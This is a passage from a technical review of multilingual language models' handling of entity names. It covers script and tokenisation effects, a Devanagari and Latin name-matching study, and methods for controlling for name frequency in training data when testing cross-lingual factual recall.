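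Unfamiliar names may also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to spelling. Gopal and colleagues invented 600 people by recombining parts of real Marathi names, and asked Qwen2.5-7B whether two names belonged to the same person. With English questions and both names in Latin script, it accepted 25.9% of the matching pairs, against 56.3% for real people. The difference between scripts was 28 points for real people and 5 for invented ones. This may not mean that script matters mainly for real entities, because the model accepted fewer pairs overall when the people were invented, which alone would have shrunk the difference.

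*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested factual recall in five languages with questions that referred to facts indirectly, through context. It found no systematic difference in recall between questions with made-up names and those with common real ones. However, the names had a different role in these questions because the model didn't have to convert or match them.

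#### Counting tokens

Even in English, most names take more than one token. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Pythia models' tokeniser split 87% of the names in a standard English dataset, most of them into two or three tokens and some into as many as 8 to 12. The difference in token count between the two languages is what matters for a translation test.

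A low token count can be misleading. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) found that mBERT, an early multilingual model, used only 1.10 tokens per word for Odia, an Indian language, compared with 1.32 for text in Latin script. The tokeniser had no entries for the Odia script, and 87.9% of its output was a single token meaning "unknown", so the model couldn't have told one Odia name from another. Converting the tokens back into text and comparing it with the original reveals this problem.

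*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes another fault that inflates the count, in the step that divides text into chunks before tokenisation. This step breaks up words in abugidas, scripts such as Devanagari that attach vowel signs to consonants. The fault also affects Arabic and Hebrew text with vowel marks, but not Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese script. More training text wouldn't fix it, although the result looks like a shortage of training text. Among the entity translation datasets, the fault is a much greater risk for IndicKLAR than for KLAR, which has no language written in an abugida.

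#### Regression

Separate accuracies for the three types are easy to read, but the groups become small when a tester also divides them by token count. A logistic regression uses all the names at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{identical} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{distance} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{source tokens} + \beta_4 \cdot \text{target tokens}$$

*p* is the probability that the language model translates a name correctly, "identical" is 1 for identical names and 0 otherwise, and "distance" is the edit distance from the table. If the coefficient for target tokens were −0.1, each extra token would multiply the odds of success by about 0.9, with the other properties held fixed. The regression needs a separate constant for each language pair, and its margins of error must account for names that occur in several pairs.

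Regression can't fully separate the effects of token count and name frequency, because the two are correlated: tokenisers give single tokens to common strings. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 7,469 fairly common first names from Florida's voter register and 12 tokenisers. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a name's frequency was associated with 2.94 times the odds that at least one tokeniser had a single token for it. An apparent penalty for extra tokens may therefore be a penalty for rare names.

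### The same people in two scripts

Gopal and colleagues made the most detailed study of how script affects a model's handling of names. They tested name matching rather than translation, so being unable to write a name can't cause a model to fail.

The researchers collected 601 pairs from Wikidata, each made up of a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Every name had a recorded form in both Devanagari and Latin script. The researchers checked each pair by hand, which mattered because Wikidata lists aliases separately for each language, and an earlier version of the dataset had sometimes combined different names. For one footballer, it gave "Kepler Laveran Lima Ferreira" in Devanagari and "Pepe" in Latin script. In the ten examples they list, the Latin version was the more familiar name, which would have exaggerated the effect of script. A translation test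 built from Wikidata aliases could contain the same mistake.

Every matching pair had a non-matching counterpart, which almost always used someone with the same occupation. For Lady Gaga, it was Reese Witherspoon. The researchers asked each question in three wordings, with the letter A meaning "yes" in half the prompts and "no" in the other half, so a model would gain nothing by always choosing the same letter.

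Qwen2.5-7B accepted fewer matching pairs in Devanagari than in Latin script with Marathi questions (8.5% against 35.1%), Hindi questions (16.4% against 41.1%) and English questions (28.2% against 56.3%). It correctly rejected at least 98.6% of non-matching pairs in every condition, so its typical error was to reject a matching pair. In Devanagari, it accepted Indian names only slightly more often than foreign ones (9.4% against 8.3% with Marathi questions), although Indian names are presumably more common in that script.

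The effect also appeared in Malayalam, which has its own script and belongs to a different language family from Marathi. For 374 of the same people, Qwen accepted 48.8% of matching pairs in Latin script and 5.3% in Malayalam script. In a new run with the same people in Devanagari, the figures were 41.0% and 10.4%. The gap was larger for Malayalam (43.5 points against 30.6), but more than half of that difference came from the higher score in Latin script. The Malayalam test is also less well controlled, because 571 of its 760 names were transliterated automatically. A Malayalam speaker approved the spellings, but they may be less common in real text than those in the original dataset.

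Other models were harder to compare because they differed in how readily they accepted pairs. In Devanagari with Marathi questions, Gemma-2-2b accepted 91.8% of matching pairs, but also about 75% of non-matching ones. The gap between scripts was 25.8 points for Mistral-Small-24B and only 6.9 points for Sarvam-M, a model of the same size and family with extra training on Indian languages. But Sarvam-M also accepted 34.4% of non-matching Devanagari pairs, compared with 0.8% for Mistral, so the smaller gap doesn't show by itself that Sarvam-M was better at recognising people.

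#### Knowledge that accuracy can hide

Gopal and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" instead of having it write an answer. A margin above zero counts as yes. A model can consistently give matching pairs higher margins than non-matching ones and still answer no to nearly all pairs, if most margins are below zero.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures the ordering alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair has a higher margin than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, with ties counting as half:

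$$\text{AUROC} = P(m_{\text{match}} > m_{\text{non-match}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(m_{\text{match}} = m_{\text{non-match}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means the margins separate matching from non-matching pairs no better than chance, and 1 means every matching pair ranks above every non-matching one. Suppose three matching pairs have margins of −1, −2 and −3, and three non-matching pairs have margins of −2.5, −5 and −6. All the margins are below zero, so the model answers no every time and accepts none of the matching pairs. But the matching pair has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. With a threshold of −2.25 instead of zero, the model would accept two of the three matching pairs and reject all three non-matching pairs.

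This is roughly what happened in Malayalam, where Qwen accepted only 5.3% of matching pairs but had an AUROC of 0.925. To see how much of the Devanagari failure had the same cause, the researchers added one constant to every margin. They chose the constant on one set of people and tested it on 120 others. With Marathi questions, balanced accuracy rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. The model accepted 80.8% of matching pairs, up from 5.8%, and wrongly accepted 5.0% of non-matching pairs, up from 0.8%. These figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because each decision here is based on the average of a person's six prompts. The best linear probe reached 93.3%, so the constant closed 87% of the gap in balanced accuracy between the model's original answers and the probe.

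Script shifted the threshold and also made Qwen somewhat worse at telling the pairs apart. AUROC was 0.037 lower in Devanagari than in Latin script with Marathi questions, and 0.065 lower in Malayalam. This loss was far smaller than the fall in accuracy suggests.

A translation test can hide knowledge in a similar way, although it has no threshold between yes and no. If a model slightly prefers the English name to the Korean one, it writes the English name every time and scores zero, however highly it ranks the correct Korean name. A tester can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the correct name and to the names of other entities of the same type, all in the target language. Names with more tokens tend to have lower total probabilities, so the names compared should have similar numbers of tokens. This is an easier task than translation, but it can reveal knowledge that stays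 hidden when the model answers in the wrong language.

#### Spelling or identity?

The probe could have succeeded by detecting similar spelling rather than identity, because two names for one person often look alike. The string classifier that at first did as well as the probe used only five features of the two Devanagari names, including character overlap and difference in length. These were enough because most matching pairs were longer and shorter versions of one name, while the non-matching pairs named people with similar occupations but without similarly spelled names.

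When the researchers used non-matching names that looked more alike and retrained both classifiers, the probe still scored higher than the string classifier (90.8% against 79.6%). The probe now got 65.3% of the pairs that the string classifier got wrong right. The result was similar with English questions, where the probe scored 87.9%. So the hidden states carry information that the five features don't capture. That information might be identity, but it could also be subtler spelling patterns or how familiar the names are.

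Close matches in spelling were available for only 144 of the 601 pairs, because unrelated people rarely have names as similar as two versions of one name. The cases that matter most for identity are those where a person's two names look quite different, but only 18 of the 120 matching pairs in the test set were clearly of this kind. The probe recognised 39% of them and the string classifier 22%, both poor results from a small sample.

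For translation, the equivalent check is to train a probe on some name pairs and test it on unrelated names, with wrong answers that look as much like the source name as the right answer does. For *Allemagne*, the wrong answers should be other countries whose names are about as far from it in edit distance as "Germany" is.

#### What patching located

To find where script influenced the answer, the researchers copied hidden states from runs with Latin names into runs with Devanagari names. They used only pairs that Qwen reliably got wrong with the Devanagari name and right with at least one Latin name. This left only 12 test pairs for Marathi questions, 15 for Hindi and 24 for English.

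The model's answer was most sensitive to the state of the second name. With Marathi questions, replacing that state raised the yes-minus-no margin by an average of 2.66 over layers 10 to 18, compared with 0.12 for the first name and 0.61 for the question mark. The effect was strongest at about layer 16 of 28 and had largely disappeared by layer 18, where the question mark became more important. Replacing the states of both names and the question mark throughout layers 12 to 17 corrected 50% of the model's errors with Marathi questions and 71% with English ones, and the model did not start accepting non-matching pairs.

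After the names were exchanged, the second position still mattered and the first did not, probably because a model that reads from left to right can't compare the names until it reaches the second. The invented people produced the same pattern, though more weakly. A state copied from the wrong person's Latin name also helped. The right person's state had a clear advantage with Marathi questions, but not with Hindi or English ones. Patching therefore located a place where Qwen compares names, but provided little evidence that Qwen stores a person's identity there.

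A final experiment supports this reading. The researchers measured how Latin spellings changed the model's state at the second name in 361 training pairs. They then added the average change to that state when the model read new Devanagari pairs. With Marathi questions, Qwen's acceptance of matching pairs rose from 6.5% to 33.5%, and it still rejected 98.5% of non-matching ones. But adding a constant to the final margin worked almost as well, with 31.2% of matching pairs accepted and 98.8% of non-matching pairs rejected. The same intervention raised acceptance of Latin pairs from 34.0% to 62.9%. Most of the gain came from making the model more likely to answer yes, regardless of script.

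### Does splitting a name do harm in itself?

Fragmentation is an obvious possible explanation for these results. Qwen's tokeniser split the Devanagari names into 16.5 tokens on average and the Latin ones into 5.7. The quarter of pairs with the largest difference in token count gained most from the switch to Latin script, 6.34 points of margin against 3.78 for the quarter with the smallest. Over individual pairs, however, the rank correlation between the difference in token count and the gain was only 0.146. Llama and Gemma split Devanagari names into fewer tokens, about 10 and 9, yet script still affected their answers.

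The automatic conversions to Latin letters tested this more directly. They cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but didn't reliably improve Qwen's answers. With Marathi questions, accuracy across matching and non-matching pairs combined was 53.7% for Devanagari names and 52.3% to 54.8% for the converted ones. With English questions, it fell from 66.7% to between 55.0% and 57.9%. When the researchers used the same procedure to insert the recorded Latin names instead, accuracy returned to its usual level for Latin script, 70.6% with Marathi questions and 78.1% with English ones, so the problem was the converted spellings rather than the substitution procedure.

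Shorter token sequences were clearly not enough, but the experiment doesn't show that fragmentation is harmless. The conversion also produced odd spellings like *naremdra modi*, which may have cancelled the benefit of fewer tokens. The researchers did not test a correct but unfamiliar Latin spelling, which would have separated the two effects.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian as a controlled case because Serbian speakers write the same words in both Latin and Cyrillic, with entirely different tokens. The study compared sentences, but names could be compared the same way. Serbian spells foreign names by sound, so George Eliot is *Džordž Eliot* in Latin script and Џорџ Елиот in Cyrillic. Translating both into English would show the effect of script with the language and spelling rules held constant. Comparing *Džordž Eliot* with "George Eliot" would show the effect of the familiar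 English spelling within one script.

#### Correlations and matched names

Other studies mostly agree that models perform worse on heavily split text, but disagree on how much the splitting contributes. *The Token Tax* (2025) regressed accuracy on tokens per word for ten models and five school subjects, using African languages, English and French. In all 50 regressions, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose. But languages with many tokens per word also have less training text, and the paper acknowledges that its slopes probably reflect both.

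Comparing questions within one language avoids that problem. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) compared the English questions that each of four models answered correctly with those it got wrong. On a set of geography questions, the ones that Phi, Mistral and Qwen got wrong contained significantly more split words. For Llama, the difference was in the opposite direction. Rare place names are more likely to be split, and questions about them are also harder, so splitting may not have caused the errors even in the other three models. Pawar and colleagues describe tokenisation as a weak cause.

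To control for frequency, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of first names, each with one single-token name and one name of two or three tokens. They matched the names in each pair on frequency, length, and associated ethnic and gender groups. The two kinds of name still led to different internal scores for traits such as competence and trustworthiness. These scores reflect social associations rather than facts about an entity, and the researchers couldn't see how often each name occurred in the training text. The matching procedure would work equally well for cities or companies in a translation test.

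#### Splitting the same text differently

The cleanest way to change fragmentation is to encode the same text with different tokens. A tokeniser always splits "Germany" in the same way, but its vocabulary usually contains smaller pieces that spell the same word. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-tokenised the prompts of 20 English benchmarks in this way. The table gives their results on questions based on Wikidata, the most relevant of the 20 to factual recall.

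| Instruction-tuned model | Normal tokens | Random smaller pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 66.2% | 60.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.2% | 44.4% | 41.0% |

Splitting the text hurt all three models' performance somewhat, but Qwen still answered 72.2% of the questions when they were split into single letters. Ordinary fragmentation probably does less harm, because the models had never seen these token sequences in training, whereas a Marathi name that always takes 16 tokens is familiar to them in that form.

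English may also be a favourable case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages, with tasks such as reading comprehension and school mathematics. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its performance, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. Performance fell more in languages that the tokeniser already split more finely. The main comparison leaves out Marathi and Malayalam because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters, leaving little to break up. The method therefore can't show how much better Qwen would do on the names in Gopal and colleagues' study if those names were split into longer tokens.

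Re-splitting names also doesn't work with the base models in Liu and colleagues' translation test. Zheng and colleagues found that base models appeared to treat unusual token sequences as misspellings and imitated them, producing strings such as "haviin gauests". A tester would have to use instruction-tuned models, or compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of letting the model generate text.

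#### Short names that fail

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for the same facts in English, using different names for each fact's subject. Their dataset contains 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names taken from Wikipedia redirects. Changes to punctuation, capital letters or accents had the least effect on whether a model answered correctly, while aliases and abbreviations had a much larger effect. Initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Long versions of a name tended to give the same result as the usual one, perhaps because they contain recognisable parts of it.

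The usual name for an entity didn't always produce the most accurate answer. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked what sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question used the name Pepillo II. A translation test that uses one name per entity could therefore underestimate how much information the model has about it, even without a change of language or script.

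Nishida and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Gopal and colleagues, who saw a recovery with recorded Latin names but not with converted ones. In both studies, a model could succeed with one form of an entity's name and fail with another. Frequency may be part of the reason, since Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy was associated both with how often a particular form occurred in the training text and with how often the entity occurred under any of its names.

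## Controlling for how often a name appears in training data

Language models are trained on far more text about France than about most other countries, which should make them better at both translating "France" and recalling facts about it. Translation scores and factual recall could therefore rise together even if a model learned names and facts separately. This makes name frequency the main confounder.

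*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training corpus of OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared very often, while the vast majority appeared far less. Countries with larger areas tended to appear more often (the logarithms of frequency and area had a correlation of 0.62), so common and rare names also tend to differ in the size of the country they refer to.

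There is less evidence about translation than about recall. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, had 13 systems translate 5,082 English questions containing names into Korean, and sorted the entities into five bands by Wikipedia page views. Name accuracy varied between bands, while general translation quality hardly changed, with COMET scores of 0.83 or 0.84 in every band. The reported variation in name accuracy is 0.00224. If this is a variance, the bands typically differed from their average by about five percentage points. All 13 systems also did better on plants and natural places than on other types of entity, and page views didn't fully account for the differences between types. Comparisons should therefore match names by type as well as frequency.

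### Four counts

"Frequency" can refer to four different counts. The table uses the fact (United Kingdom, capital, London) in English and Japanese.

| Count | What to search for | What it probably affects |
|---|---|---|
| Name in language A | "United Kingdom" in English text | Reading and writing the English name |
| Name in language B | イギリス in Japanese text | Reading and writing the Japanese name |
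| Both names together | Documents with both "United Kingdom" and イギリス | Learning that one name translates the other |
| Subject with object | "United Kingdom" with "London", and イギリス with ロンドン | Learning the fact in each language |

The last of these is the fact frequency, which needs a separate count for each language.

Text that mixes languages can improve translation without much improving other skills. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English plus French, German or Spanish. Removing the 2% of documents that mixed languages cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Putting back only the documents that contained translations restored it to 20.2. Removing all the mixed-language documents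 had less effect on two tests with the question and the passage in different languages, where the average score fell from 30.4 to 27.5 on one and rose from 21.7 to 23.2 on the other.

These tests supply a passage containing the answer, so they measure reading rather than factual recall. The translations were also of whole sentences. Even so, models could plausibly memorise names paired with their translations from documents that mix languages.

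### Following one model through training

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of fact frequency across languages. They chose OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, because its training corpus (Dolma) and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are public. They tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, when the model had read about 1.7 trillion tokens. The test used 1,197 KLAR facts from 12 relations, in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the Dolma documents that contained both the subject and the object.

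English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and barely improved afterwards. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off before step 2,000, and the final model recalled only 18% to 20% of the facts in these languages. French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish, which share a script with English, kept improving for much longer.

#### What the correlation of 0.93 measures

The correlation between log fact frequency and the probability of recall was weak at training steps 5,000 and 10,000, 0.95 at step 30,000, and 0.93 at step 400,000. A model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so the probability of recall has to be calculated over a group of facts. The 0.93 therefore appears to be a correlation over groups of facts with similar frequency, which is usually much higher than a correlation over individual facts.

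Suppose a tester sorts facts into five equal groups by frequency, and a model recalls 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of them. The correlation across the five groups is 1, because recall rises by the same amount from each group to the next. Across individual facts it is only 0.28, because every group contains both successes and failures. Nishida and colleagues calculated correlations across individual questions and found values between 0.10 and 0.24. They also used English questions and other models, and measured the frequency of names rather than of facts, so the method of calculation may not explain the whole difference.

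The 0.93 correlation also combines all 12 languages. The model recalls most English facts, which are common in Dolma, and few Arabic facts, which are rare there, so part of the correlation reflects differences between languages. But the same trend appears within individual languages. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents, although few Russian facts were that common.

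#### Predicting recall from frequency

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall from frequency alone. For each language, they chose the frequency threshold that gave the most accurate predictions and predicted that the model would recall every fact at or above it. The predictions were right for 60% of facts in Spanish and up to 84% in Greek.

They compare this with random guessing, but a better baseline is a rule that ignores name frequency and always predicts the more common outcome. The table shows this comparison, using their error counts from a version of the test that excludes facts whose names were identical in two or more languages.

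| Language | Facts | Recalled | Always predicting the more common outcome | Frequency threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1,166 | 17% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Arabic | 1,197 | 18% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| English | 914 | 82% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Russian | 1,084 | 31% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| French | 943 | 60% | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Spanish | 933 | 53% | 53.3% | 58.5% |

Across all 12 languages, the threshold improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Greek had the highest accuracy because the model recalled so few Greek facts that predicting failure was usually right. Frequency could still have a large effect on recall. For example, if a model recalled 5% of rare facts and 45% of common ones, failure would be the best prediction for every fact.

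#### Rare facts that the model recalled

In every language except English, the model recalled many facts below the threshold, from 134 in French to 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English. They were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. Languages in non-Latin scripts also had many for musical instruments and manufacturers, while Latin-script languages had them across more relations, including country of citizenship.

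Copying can't explain most of these successes. In the non-Latin scripts, none of the answers was identical to the English one, and in the Latin-script languages only 3% to 12% were. The model's hidden states for these questions were also closer to those for the English versions than they were for rare facts it got wrong. This supports transfer but isn't conclusive, since two questions may produce similar states just because the model has found the same answer to both.

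Relations with few possible answers are also the easiest to guess. The threshold for "rare" was 12 documents in Spanish but 3,485 in Arabic, so 209 of the 210 Arabic facts that the model recalled counted as rare. The model may still have learned some of them from Arabic text.

### Removing names from the training text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested transfer more directly by controlling the training data. They continued training an English model, enlarged to 572 million parameters, on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text. They prepared several versions of this text, some without the sentences that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. They then tested whether each resulting model could identify the correct object of a fact among five plausible candidates.

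| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, but none that named a subject or object | 47.2% |
| No sentences that named both subject and object | 40.0% |
| No sentences that named the subject | 32.4% |
| Subject named only in neutral filler sentences | 28.0% |

The model trained without Persian sentences about the subjects scored only 6.4 points higher than the model with no Persian training, so it had transferred little knowledge from English. Adding filler sentences that contained the Persian names but not the facts lowered accuracy further. This suggests that a name's frequency matters largely because names mentioned more often usually appear with more facts, though the repetitive filler may also have harmed the model.

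Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in the English text. Of the facts that the model without Persian mentions got right in English, it also got 46% to 51% right in Persian when the subject appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times in the English text. When the subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times, its accuracy was close to that of the model with no Persian training.

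Accuracy also rose with how often a subject had appeared in the original Persian text. Oji and colleagues had deleted those sentences before training, so Persian frequency couldn't have caused this directly. They think this is probably because entities prominent in Persian text tend to be prominent in English text too. Without control over the training data, researchers could easily have mistaken this correlation for an effect of Persian exposure.

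### How to count

Counting exactly how often a name appears requires a model with a public training corpus, such as OLMo, and a searchable index of that corpus. Liu and colleagues used WIMBD, a search tool that can count the documents containing both of two given strings. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, compressed the 11 terabytes of Dolma into a 4-terabyte index. Looking up 100 entities took 20 minutes with the index and 20 hours with an ordinary text search. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3, which took 16 powerful computers seven days.

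A study of how knowledge develops should count only the text that the model had been trained on by each checkpoint, as in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. It also matters whether names are counted together by sentence or by document. In the Persian experiment, removing sentences that named both subject and object left much of the information in place, probably because documents often spread a fact over several sentences. Counting by document captures more of these facts, but it also includes long documents that mention the two names in unrelated passages.

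#### Shared and ambiguous names

"France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so searching for them doesn't show which language a document is in. Liu and colleagues gave both languages the combined count. They then removed facts whose subject and object matched those in another language, which reduced the French facts from 1,197 to 943. When they repeated the analysis, they found almost the same pattern. Identifying the language of each document would give separate counts. The combined count is partly justified, though, because the tokens for "Paris" are the same in either language and a model can learn about the city from both.

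Some names are ambiguous within a language. A search for "Georgia" finds both the country and the US state, and "us" is both an alias of the United States and a pronoun. Mozafari and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove aliases that commonly refer to anything else. Nishida and colleagues used entity linking, where software uses context to identify the entity each mention refers to. This can separate the two Georgias, but it misses some mentions. After the researchers excluded names with a count of zero, only about 4,300 of their 30,560 test items remained. Ambiguity is less of a problem for fact frequency, since a document that mentions both Georgia and Tbilisi is probably about the country.

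#### Substitutes for closed models

Most companies don't publish their training data, so researchers estimate how often a name appears in it from substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with actual counts for 2,000 entities and found a rank correlation of 0.755. The correlation would probably be lower for a typical set of names, because they selected only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each of five types. It was only 0.10 within the rare group and 0.41 within the common group. Page views may therefore distinguish famous entities from obscure ones but be almost useless for ranking the obscure ones by frequency.

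The same researchers counted page views only up to the end of 2024, the training corpus's cut-off date, because later news can make an entity such as Greenland much more popular.

Another substitute is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), this number correlated at 0.502 with how well models recognised entities. For 78 questions with English page-view data, page views correlated at 0.774, and the number of editions added nothing once a regression included both. These correlations show which substitute better predicts a model's performance, not which is closer to the training counts. For translation, the number of editions also can't show whether an entity is common in English but rare in Korean, because each entity has a single number for all languages. Page views for each language edition can capture some of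 that difference.

A third substitute for counting names in training data is to measure how much Wikidata covers each entity. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by how many statements Wikidata contains about them, and found that GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% in the lowest group to 39% in the highest. But He and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.291 between how often entities appear in Wikidata facts and how often they appear in Dolma. *Think Before You Link* (2026) distinguishes unpopular entities, which have few page views or incoming links, from those with little Wikidata coverage, and notes that an entity can be popular but poorly covered. None of these substitutes measures how often two names appear together.

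### Methods of control

One way to control for frequency is to compare matched pairs of names. For each name the model translates correctly, the tester finds a name of the same type that the model fails to translate, with similar counts in both languages. If the model gives consistent facts more often for the correctly translated names, these counts can't explain the difference. Matching is easy to understand, but it discards many names. A model may translate nearly all very common names and almost no very rare ones, so most matches will come from the middle of the frequency range.

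Testers can group names into frequency bands and compare translation with consistency within each band. He et al. used four bands: up to 1,000 mentions, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and more than 100,000. Some confounding remains, because the most common names in a band can still have ten times as many mentions as the rarest.

Their results also show why the subject and object need separate frequency bands. They asked OLMo-2-13B to confirm marriages between a person with at least 100,000 mentions and one with at most 1,000. In the 1,005 cases where Wikidata listed the famous person as the subject, the model confirmed 33.7% of the marriages when the question began with that person and 14.6% when it began with the less-mentioned spouse. When both people were famous, it confirmed 56.3% in either order.

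*Regression.* A regression can include all four counts at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_{\text{entity}} + \gamma_{\text{pair}} + \beta T + \delta_1 \ln(1+f_A) + \delta_2 \ln(1+f_B) + \delta_3 \ln(1+f_{AB}) + \delta_4 \ln(1+g_A) + \delta_5 \ln(1+g_B)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model answers a question about the entity correctly in both languages, and *T* is 1 if it translates the entity's name correctly and 0 otherwise. The *f* terms count how often the name appears in each language and how often both names appear together. The *g* terms count how often the subject and object appear together in each language. Adding 1 allows for counts of zero.

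The entity constant α accounts for anything about an entity that is the same in every language, such as its overall fame. The language-pair constant γ accounts for differences in the amount of training text in each language. The coefficient β then measures whether facts about the same entity are more consistent in the language pairs where the model can translate its name. Entities whose facts are consistent in every pair, or in none, provide no information about β.

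*Partial correlation.* This method removes the part of each score that a straight line through frequency can predict, then correlates what is left. For translation *T*, consistency *C* and log frequency *F*, the formula is:

$$r_{TC \cdot F} = \frac{r_{TC} - r_{TF}\, r_{CF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TF}^2)(1 - r_{CF}^2)}}$$

Suppose translation and consistency have a correlation of 0.75, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with frequency. The result is:

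$$\frac{0.75 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.64)(1 - 0.64)}} = \frac{0.11}{0.36} \approx 0.31$$

Before controlling for name frequency, translation accounts for 56% of the variation in consistency (0.75²). Afterwards, it accounts for about 9% of the variation that frequency leaves unexplained.

A poor measure of frequency makes the adjustment too small. If page views correlated at 0.75 with true frequency, and their errors were unrelated to the translation and consistency scores, they would correlate at only 0.6 with each score. The partial correlation between translation and consistency would then be 0.61, twice the correct value, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that frequency explained little of the relationship.

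Nishida and colleagues used partial correlation to separate the frequency of a particular name from the total frequency of the entity under all its names. For entities' usual names, the correlation between name frequency and accuracy was between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on the model, but fell to between −0.08 and 0.01 when they controlled for total frequency. Total frequency still had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.20 with accuracy when they controlled for name frequency. Counting only the name in the prompt may therefore miss much of the model's exposure to the entity, so the counts should include aliases.

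Each method must also use frequency at the right level. In the entity translation study by Liu and colleagues, the correlations are over language pairs, so the control must be the average log frequency for each pair rather than the frequency of individual names.

### When control removes the effect of interest

All these methods treat frequency as a nuisance variable, but exposure may be how a model learns to share a representation between two names. A model trained on many English and Japanese documents about the United Kingdom has more opportunities to learn that the country's English and Japanese names are used in similar ways. If so, frequency creates the shared representation, which then improves both translation and consistency. Adjusting for frequency would remove part of that effect, a mistake known as overcontrol.

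If frequency completely determined which entities have a shared representation, the partial correlation would be zero even if every consistent answer depended on that representation. It would also be zero if the model had no shared representations and learned each name and fact separately, with more success for common ones, so the correlations alone can't distinguish these two cases.

The risk of adjusting for frequency depends on which count a researcher uses. The safest is how often the subject and object appear together in the second language, because it measures the model's chance to learn the fact directly in that language, which is the main alternative to transfer. Adjusting for English frequency is riskier because English exposure seems to be part of how transfer happens. Oji and colleagues found that facts about subjects rare in English hardly transferred to Persian.

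The number of documents containing both names is probably the riskiest count to control for, because the model may learn the link between the names from those documents. When Shao and colleagues removed mixed-language documents, the share of words whose closest match in the other language was the correct translation fell from 40.7% to 19.7% at layer 6 of 24, and from 68.7% to 55.1% at layer 12. For whole sentences, it fell only from 60.6% to 55.9% at layer 6 and from 93.7% to 92.5% at layer 12. Names are more like single words than sentences, so controlling for this count could remove much of the link that a translation test tries to detect.

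A researcher can report the correlation between translation accuracy and consistency without adjustment, then adjusted for fact frequency in each language, then adjusted for all four counts. The last figure shows only whether translation scores improve a prediction of consistency based on the counts. If it is close to zero, they add little, but a shared representation may still be responsible for the consistent answers. Examining the hidden states can help settle this if the names compared have similar frequencies.

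Changing the training text would be a stronger test. A researcher could vary how often an entity's names in two languages appear together while keeping the facts in each language the same, then measure both translation and recall. If extra co-occurrences improved only translation, the model would probably have memorised the pair of names. If they also helped it answer questions in one language using facts it had read only in the other, the model would be using the link between the names for more than translation.

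## Checking translation scores against the model's internal states

A model may translate イギリス as "United Kingdom" only because it has memorised the pair, even when a tester has ruled out spelling and name frequency as explanations. Translation scores aren't enough to identify memorisation because they measure only the output. If the two names share a representation, the model's internal state for イギリス should work in place of its state for "United Kingdom", even in an English question unrelated to translation.

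### What each method can show

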